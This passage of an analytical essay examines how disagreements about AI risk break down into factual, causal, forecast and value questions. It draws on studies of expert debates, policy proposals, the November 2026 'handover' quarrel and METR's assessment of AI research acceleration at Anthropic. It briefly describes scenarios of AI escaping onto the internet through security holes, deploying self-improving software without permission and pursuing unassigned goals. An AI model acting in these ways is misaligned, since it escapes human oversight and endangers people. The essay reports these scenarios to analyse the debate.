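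This summary of a long argument is useful, but several of its details are doubtful. In both the causal and factual roots, LeCun disputes the same premise of Yampolskiy's. If LeCun came to accept that a catastrophe would be unrecoverable, both disagreements would probably disappear, so they look like one root counted twice.

The root clash over forecasts may not be a clash, because AI could improve gradually, as LeCun expects, and still end up modifying itself, as Yampolskiy expects. Agreement about the pace of progress also wouldn't resolve the four other clashes, because Yampolskiy could accept slow progress and still insist that nobody can keep complex software free of bugs for a hundred years.

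Even the two conclusions are arguably compatible. An aviation engineer can think the risk of crashes is manageable while admitting that nobody can guarantee there will never be another. LeCun and Yampolskiy may therefore disagree partly about how much safety is enough. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but that leaves open how small a chance of it each would accept. This is largely a question of values, but the analysis lists no evaluative root for the pair.

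### Premises the guests never stated

Much of a disagreement can depend on premises that the models add. In the dispute about jobs between Altman and Dalio, three of the four roots, including both roots about values, set Altman's words against premises that the models supplied for Dalio. One of these premises is that a change that harms many people calls for emergency planning even if it benefits people on average. Dalio may well agree, since he did call for a serious plan, but nobody asked him whether he holds this premise.

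Two doctoral students checked the extraction by working through 30 summaries themselves and then reviewing the 200 arguments that the models had extracted from them. Both students accepted 196 without reservation, and neither found anything invented. This was an improvement on an earlier version, for which one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. The results are good evidence that the models can find the arguments in a summary. However, the models also wrote the summaries, and the check would not reveal mistakes made at that stage.

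Koçak and colleagues report no similar human check of the later steps, which produce the percentages. For existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found the clash that ended up in the final list 74% of the time. Both models matched the final judgment about whether the clash was a root in 72.5% of cases.

The sample is also limited because one host chose the guests, and the analysis pairs opinions from 2018 with opinions from 2026 as if the speakers were answering each other. The confidence intervals account for each conclusion appearing in many pairs, but they treat conclusions from the same guest as independent. The intervals are probably too narrow, since guests averaged more than five conclusions per appearance.

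### Whether facts and values are really in the background

The expected shares rest on the assumption that people dispute each type of premise in proportion to how often they state it. But people often cite facts because nobody disputes them. Yampolskiy's argument includes the fact that perpetual motion is impossible, which raises the expected share of factual roots even though LeCun would never contest that fact. Factual roots would therefore fall short of their expected share in almost any argument, and they do in all three debates, by 20 to 27 percentage points.

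Koçak and colleagues reply that their comparisons between debates do not depend on this baseline. That is a fair defence of the finding that forecasts matter more for jobs than for companionship, but it doesn't show that disagreements about existential risk are unusually free of factual disputes. The figure of about a fifth of all roots is easier to defend than the claim that this is half of what one should expect.

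The paper also discusses the objection that speakers leave their values unsaid, so a study of their words would wrongly count unstated values as agreement. One reply is that the models recover unstated premises, which make up 42.5% of all evaluative premises in the data. The other is that the 2023 adversarial collaboration also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs.

Neither reply fully answers the objection. The models can recover a value that an argument depends on, but a value that makes someone worry about one danger and ignore another may not appear in any argument. And the participants in 2023 had little reason to mention their values, because they were estimating a probability, and people's values should have little effect on such an estimate.

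Values may play a larger role in these disagreements than the study's summary suggests. Among all the clashes on existential risk, 16% concern values, almost the same as the expected 17%. The share falls to 11% only when derivative clashes are left out, because the models classified many disputes about values as consequences of other disagreements. This is often reasonable, since two people who agreed that AI would kill everyone would probably stop arguing about whether building it was desirable. But the 11% figure depends on this classification, which already looks doubtful in the case of LeCun and Yampolskiy.

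Some disputes fit the five types badly. The investor Marc Andreessen argues that claims about AI destroying humanity are untestable and therefore not science. Yudkowsky describes a specific way it could happen, in which an AI finds security holes and escapes onto the internet. Koçak and colleagues classify this disagreement about testability as factual, but elsewhere they recoded a similar dispute between the same two men as evaluative. They acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good grounds for a belief.

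### Optimists who contradict one another

The models also grouped arguments that rely on the same causal story, which gave 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic stories about existential risk. The most common pessimistic story, told by 12 guests, is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminates humanity. The most common optimistic story, told by 10 guests, is that nobody can see a credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

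Several of the guests' reasons for optimism conflict with each other. Five guests think AI will be harmless because it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals, and four rely on human oversight and the ability to switch AI off. Four others think a truly intelligent system would be too wise to pursue a destructive goal, and three expect advanced AI to leave people alone out of indifference or protect them out of curiosity. Someone who relies on being able to switch AI off should be alarmed by a future in which human survival depends on an AI's wisdom or curiosity.

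Koçak and colleagues compare only optimists with pessimists, so their percentages include none of these conflicts. Running the same comparison within each side would take little work and might show that some allies disagree more deeply than some opponents. The catalogue could also supply answers for a morphological field. One guest, for instance, argued that some people would survive because an AI that destroyed civilisation would still depend on human infrastructure and so would die out with it. Arguments that only one guest made are a good place to start looking for new ideas, though they may already be in the literature.

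### What five policy proposals depend on

A policy proposal has premises too, although its authors seldom list them. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a CSET report, worked out the assumptions behind five American proposals. (The lead author is Mina Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.) The proposals were:

- OpenAI's account of how it manages the risks of its own most advanced models, from October 2023;
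- *Zero Trust AI Governance*, in which three campaigning organisations call for strict enforcement of consumer protection, competition and anti-discrimination law;
- a paper by 24 scholars that recommends safety standards and licences;
- SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models that the governor vetoed in September 2024;
- a framework by four US senators for reducing extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons.

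For each proposal, the researchers asked why to govern AI, what to govern, who should do it and how. They then looked at how the answers depend on one another. SB 1047, for example, has outside auditors check that developers comply. That can work only if enough competent auditors exist and developers give them access, so the bill assumes both.

| Assumption | Proposals that depend on it |
|---|---|
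| Safety and risk-management standards are necessary | All five |
| Developers, users and governments need to share information | All five |
| Governments have enough technical talent | Four |
| Outside auditors are able to audit AI systems | Four |
| Developers can turn general guidance into practice | Four |
| Tracking risks before they cause harm is effective | All except *Zero Trust* |
| Preventing the theft or leaking of models is effective | OpenAI, SB 1047, the senators |
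| Risks are best managed when a model is deployed | OpenAI only |
| Developers can shut a model down completely | SB 1047 only |

The proposals agree more about institutions than about techniques. Two or three proposals rely on each of several techniques, such as watermarking AI output or monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power, but they aren't always the same proposals. Most of the proposals also share some questionable assumptions. Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found auditors lacked independence and audit standards were poorly defined, which would be a problem for four of the five proposals.

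This makes a shared assumption a good target for public money, because training competent auditors would help all four plans at once. But it would be a poor crux for choosing among them, since they would all become more practical together. In the terms used for forecasters, the question has a high value of information but little value of discrimination. The assumptions that only some of the plans need are more useful for deciding which one to support.

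The table doesn't show who rejects an assumption, because the researchers marked only what each proposal addresses. For example, the scholars and the campaigners don't discuss model theft. They may consider it unimportant, or they may think it a serious problem that nobody will solve for a long time. Those two views would lead to different policies, and asking each group a single question could show which one it holds.

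The researchers also had to use their own judgment. SB 1047 makes developers liable for harm and gives the state the power to enforce the rules. They decided that this gives government most of the oversight, but another team might have called it shared. The researchers did not report whether separate analysts would find the same assumptions in the same proposals.

### RAND's search for common ground

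CSET's analysts looked for assumptions that existing proposals share. The RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) instead argues that humanity must meet two conditions to benefit from AI. People and AI must coexist in a way that lets people keep meaningful agency, and a global security arrangement must keep rival powers stable enough to build that coexistence. The two conditions depend on each other. The paper aims to turn a polarised debate into work on concrete strategies.

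Yuan (2026), a Fudan University summary of RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* published under the same title, describes the debate as a choice between rushing ahead and treating AI as an existential threat. According to the summary, RAND finds common ground in the wish to keep options open. Although rivals, the United States and China both want to avoid futures "where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed".

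The diagnosis combines the value judgment that human agency is worth keeping with the causal claim that coexistence requires stability between states. Few people would reject the value judgment. The causal claim is easier to dispute, since someone who expects one country to gain a decisive lead might think its victory would provide that stability.

People may also agree on "meaningful agency" because the phrase is vague. One reader could take it to mean that elected governments can overrule AI systems, and another that people still make most decisions themselves. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it wants to move beyond definitional disagreements to real-world implications. But a definition was a large part of the problem in a public quarrel that broke out in November 2026.

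### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said that he wanted people to have agency over the future.

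Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing government over to AI but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases to let AI do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

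Sorting the quarrel by type of premise separates several questions that the word "handover" runs together.

| Type | Question | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Is letting AI make decisions in one field a handover? | Amodei distinguishes tasks from government; the Axios report covers both |
| Factual | Does AI already do a given task more safely than people? | Supporters point to self-driving cars |
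| Forecast | Will people give authority to AI? | Some Anthropic staff think so |
| Causal | Would giving up some decisions lead to losing control of the rest? | Critics fear a slippery slope |
| Evaluative | Should people keep a decision even if AI would make it better? | Amodei has said yes in many cases |

The forecast and the value judgment are especially easy to confuse, because a person who predicts a handover may be warning against it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that only some of them think it would be good.

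Much of the quarrel would not count as a disagreement under the test that Koçak and colleagues use, because the same person could oppose a handover of society, as Wang does, and want AI to drive cars, as Amodei does. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with Amodei's reply. Wang would disagree with the unnamed employees who reportedly think people should hand authority to superintelligent systems, but those employees have not explained their reasons publicly.

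Agreeing on a definition would not settle everything, because some of Amodei's earlier remarks concern roles for AI that fall between performing a task and governing. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. He said the systems' choices could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a central job of government. In February 2026 he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that his reply did not address his previous remarks.

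Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. All of these companies, including Anthropic, which had gone public the week before, have commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Their public statements are therefore weak evidence of what their leaders believe.

More specific questions would be harder to answer with a slogan. An interviewer could give each leader the same list of decisions, such as approving a drug, setting interest rates, sentencing a criminal and launching a weapon. For each, the interviewer would ask whether AI should make the decision once it can do so better than people, who could overrule it, and whether people could realistically take back control of the decision ten years later. The last question is the causal one about the slippery slope, and neither side offered evidence on it in November.

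## When the disagreement lies in a whole outlook

People may start with a general outlook, such as a sense that the world changes slowly, and give whatever answers fit it. The methods described so far assume the opposite order, in which people answer smaller questions first and build a conclusion from them. When the outlook comes first, an analyst could still list the answers neatly, but changing one of them would hardly affect the conclusion.

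### The objection in four steps

This is probably the most serious objection to dividing positions. In full, it goes like this:

1. People answer component questions using background assumptions, such as which past events resemble AI and how far to trust a theoretical argument.
2. The same few assumptions influence most of a person's answers.
3. When an answer turns out to be wrong, the person can keep the outlook by revising some other belief.
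4. People with different background assumptions also disagree about what new evidence shows, so evidence on the component questions won't bring them together.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known argument that an outlook can survive a failed prediction. He argued that experience tests beliefs in groups, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is false, but logic doesn't determine which belief to give up. Someone who expected AI to have caused mass unemployment by now could abandon that forecast, or decide that companies are slow to adopt AI or that the statistics miss the effect.

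In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), Robert Fogelin argued for something close to the last step. In his view, people can settle a dispute by argument only if they share enough background beliefs to recognise the same things as good reasons. He thought the opposing sides in some disputes, such as the one over abortion, lack this shared background, so even fair-minded and well-informed people cannot resolve them rationally.

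Quine's point doesn't make every rescue of an outlook reasonable. Suppose a woman gives her outlook a 50% chance of being right. Her outlook makes some event 90% likely, and the rival outlook makes it 30% likely. If the event doesn't happen, her confidence should fall to 12.5%:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

She may have an excellent excuse, but the 10% probability she gave to failure beforehand already covered every excuse. This discipline works only if she states her probabilities before she knows the result.

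Andrew Lugg replied to Fogelin in 1986 that people often find common ground while they argue, even if they started with little. Richard Feldman also disagreed with Fogelin, arguing in 2005 that when neither side can show that it is right, both may have good reason to suspend judgment, which is also a rational outcome. Whether the dispute about AI is deep in Fogelin's sense depends on how far people's background assumptions determine their answers.

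### Slow change or a more intelligent species

In the adversarial collaboration run by Rosenberg and colleagues, many of the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that the rapid extinction of humanity is therefore unlikely. The worried participants started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents.

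Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. One group thought it extraordinary to claim that AI will kill everyone, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The other thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity will keep surviving alongside something more intelligent.

The groups also differed on how much to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. Blake, a sceptic, said that theories usually fail in practice unless they have a firm basis in something like mathematics. Worried participants relied more on multi-step theoretical arguments, and some thought AI would change the world too much for past frequencies to be a useful guide.

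Teshi, a worried participant, observed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps to disaster, while worried people multiply the probabilities of the requirements for safety. Three sceptics named the number of steps to extinction as their main disagreement. People therefore seem to choose between these two methods as part of their outlook, before they estimate any probabilities.

The choice of whom to trust is also part of a person's outlook, which would explain why each group expected to learn most from its own peers changing their minds. Of the nine sceptics who considered what they would do if leading alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, seven said they would not change their own. Gus said these researchers seem to think very differently from him, so he wasn't sure he should follow them if they changed their minds.

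However, people who shared an outlook did not always give the same answers. Both groups were split on whether very rapid economic growth would be good or bad news. Among the worried participants, six expected a lower risk if it happened and five expected a higher one. People with opposed outlooks could also agree about what an event would mean. Almost everyone thought it would be a bad sign if, by 2030, an AI wrote software that was better at writing AI software and deployed it without asking permission.

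| | Pascal (worried) | Ash (sceptic) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI does this by 2030 | 75% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 9% | 0.1% |
| Risk if it happens | 10% | 0.12% |
| Risk if it does not | 6% | 0.098% |

For Pascal and Ash, the question has a value of discrimination equal to 22% of their disagreement. If no AI does this by 2030, the gap between them will shrink from 8.9 points to 5.9. They are an unusually favourable pair, since the median across all pairs was only 1.6%, but their answers show that people can disagree about how likely an event is and still agree on which way it would move their estimates.

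Rosenberg and colleagues offer these findings as observations and did not study outlooks in detail. They suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may all contribute. Views about AI could also have come first. Someone convinced that AI is a special case might distrust past frequencies for AI and rely on them for everything else. Asking the same people about an unrelated technology would help show whether they have a general outlook or only a view about AI.

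### Normal or abnormal technology

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. They think a worldview consists of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values that reinforce one another. Someone who combines parts of both views risks being inconsistent. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

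The central claim of *AI as Normal Technology* is that AI's benefits and harms come from its deployment, so institutions have many chances to shape them however fast the models improve. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that its biggest disagreement with this view is "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to start repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years, producing systems so capable that earlier estimates of what AI can't do would no longer matter.

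The two sides don't agree on what their cruxes are. Self-improvement is the main crux for the AI Futures Project. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their original essay, because they think obstacles outside the AI system would remain however good its design became. A survey asking both sides when AI will improve itself would find a large difference, but the answer would matter much more to the AI Futures Project's conclusion than to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

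The two sides also disagree about which questions deserve an answer. People at the AI Futures Project have pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world in 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor decline because they think people's choices could lead to radically different futures, and that detailed scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. Since they decline for these reasons, an analyst should not record their response as "don't know".

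But the parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's own worldview depend on each other less than their description suggests. They say a reader could coherently accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument, because the two barely overlap. Someone could therefore hold the kind of middle position they say is hard to find, expecting AI to spread slowly through the economy but also expecting people to lose control of the most advanced systems.

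Narayanan and Kapoor mention another reason to separate the parts. They call the predictions about technology in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 eerily accurate, but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. Someone could reasonably trust his predictions about AI's capabilities more than his predictions about its social effects.

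Some of the dispute about how fast AI spreads comes from differences in reference class, the past cases a forecaster uses for comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a hospital tool that missed two-thirds of cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement.

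Both could be right about their own cases, since a hospital is cautious when it buys a specialised system, while a doctor can use a chatbot without that caution. The disagreement is then about which kind of adopter matters for the outcome. For automated AI research, the adopters are the AI companies, which are lightly regulated and very good at using AI. That supports the AI Futures Project's view on the speed of research, but it is much weaker evidence about factories or courts.

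### Four models of automated AI research

Automated research is also the topic on which people with the two outlooks find it hardest to agree on what the evidence means. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a CSET workshop held in July 2025, apparently the one at which Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini looked for near-term disagreements. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off. They often talked past one another because they had different models of automation in mind.

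| Model | What AI automates | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of research, and eventually all of it | Each improvement speeds up the next, and people drop out of the process |
| Fizzle | A growing share of research | The improvements are too small to sustain the acceleration, so progress levels off early |
| Amdahl's law | Only some kinds of work | The remaining work limits the overall pace |
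| Expanding pie | Much of today's work | Progress needs new kinds of work that only people can do |

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a process. If AI makes a share *p* of the original work *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 60% of research work six times as fast, the pace of research doubles. It also doubles if AI makes 90% of the work 2.25 times as fast. An outside observer would measure the same speed in both cases, but research could speed up much further in the second. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, research could become at most 2.5 times as fast as it was without AI in the first case, compared with ten times in the second.

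Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the disagreement between people who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress, because each group has assumptions that explain away contrary results. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, the slow-progress group could blame a lack of general intelligence, while the fast-progress group could blame poor software tools. When AI automates more tasks, the fast-progress group expects the rest to follow, and the slow-progress group replies that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. If no bottleneck has appeared, the fast-progress group can conclude that none exists, and the slow-progress group that it still lies ahead.

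This is a practical case of Quine's problem. The participants still broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it now. They also wanted better indicators, such as whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, which would be evidence for the expanding pie.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Four months ago such evidence was mostly anecdotal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company, access to internal data, and about 15 interviews. Patel changed his forecast partly because the assessment found that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace.

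The doubling is a rough estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measure, an index of benchmark scores, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

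People with different outlooks can accept all of this and draw different conclusions.

| METR's finding | Someone expecting rapid progress could say | Someone expecting slower progress could say |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | Faster research will produce better AI researchers, so the pace will keep rising | These are the easiest tasks to automate |
| There is no obvious bottleneck for the next year | There may be none | The bottleneck has not appeared yet |
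| AI can't yet make major contributions alone to the most important parts of training | Researchers already see early signs that it will | People are still the bottleneck |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, barely changed his already alarming forecast because the result was about what he had expected. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The finding was much more informative for someone with that forecast.

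Arvind Narayanan had given the opposing interpretation before METR published, in a comment on an Anthropic chart about automation. He distinguished delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion, and argued that no step in this list amounts to the one after it. He cited as a precedent companies where AI writes nearly all the code. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need people, and the benefit to users is unclear.

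METR's finding bears on one link in that chain. Using AI for research at Anthropic seems to have sped up progress, at least as measured by benchmarks. Narayanan could accept this and still doubt the later links, since he expects people to remain essential for work that nobody can specify as a task. So the new data helped with one component question but refuted neither outlook.

Other data can rule out extreme versions of an outlook. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. If half their time had gone on other work, and every piece of code still needed as much of that work as before, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise would mean that the other work was not so strict a limit, although the extra code may be worth less. The effect on the speed of research is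 harder to estimate, and Thomas Kwa, who has tried, notes that others at METR disagree with him.

To distinguish the 60% case from the 90% case, an analyst would need to know how much AI speeds up each stage of the research. METR doesn't give these figures, and Anthropic redacted details about bottlenecks along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Publishing everything might not settle the matter. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the measurements are also becoming harder to make.

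According to Cotra, Anthropic meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration if it either observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought METR's report showed that the company had already crossed it. Someone who distrusts theoretical forecasts could accept an announcement based on observed progress and still reject one based on expected progress.

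### Turning an outlook into questions

An outlook is easier to examine once an analyst has turned it into questions about reference classes, starting probabilities and evidence. Suppose Rosa is worried about AI and Sven is sceptical. They agree that the risk of existential catastrophe this century is 0.1% if AI is like earlier technologies and 40% if it is like the arrival of a more intelligent species. Rosa thinks there is a 50% chance that the species comparison is right, while Sven puts the chance at 1%.

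Their whole disagreement comes from that one number. Suppose an evaluator finds AI systems in ordinary use persistently pursuing goals that nobody gave them. Rosa and Sven both consider this ten times as likely if the species comparison is right as if it is wrong. Suppose also that an independent finding of the same strength comes later.

| | Rosa's estimate of the risk | Sven's estimate of the risk | Rosa's divided by Sven's |
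|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.5% | 40 |
| After one finding | 36% | 3.8% | 10 |
| After two findings | 40% | 20% | 2 |

The gap between Rosa and Sven widens from 20 percentage points to 33 after one finding, then narrows to about 19 after two. Because they agree on how strong the evidence is, enough of it would bring them together from very different starting points, even though the first finding alone might make their disagreement look hopeless.

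The difficult case is when they disagree on that. Sven might say that the finding is equally likely under either comparison, because AI systems imitate stories about rogue AI in their training data. His estimate would then stay at 0.5%. This seemingly deep disagreement contains a causal claim that researchers could test by training a model without those stories and seeing whether the behaviour remains.

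Trust in theoretical arguments is harder to test, though people could at least compare track records. Rosa and Sven could collect past arguments about new technology that relied on several untested steps and count how many proved right, but they would have to agree on the list. Blake cited the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000 as a theory that had little to do with reality, but someone else could say the fear was justified and programmers fixed the problem in time.

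People with each outlook could do this before METR's next assessment by writing down how likely they think it is that Anthropic's pace will double again by late 2027, stay about the same or fall back. If they give similar probabilities, neither side should later claim the result as support. Narayanan and Kapoor would need a different question, since they say their argument holds even if AI research becomes arbitrarily fast. Forecasting tournaments could test their prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

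Even trust in one's own peers can lead to a question about evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think their participants probably assumed that the people they trusted would change their minds only after seeing something convincing, and so were not simply deferring to them. An interviewer could ask a sceptic what a group of superforecasters would have to see before raising their estimates to 5%, and then ask a worried participant how likely the group is to see it.
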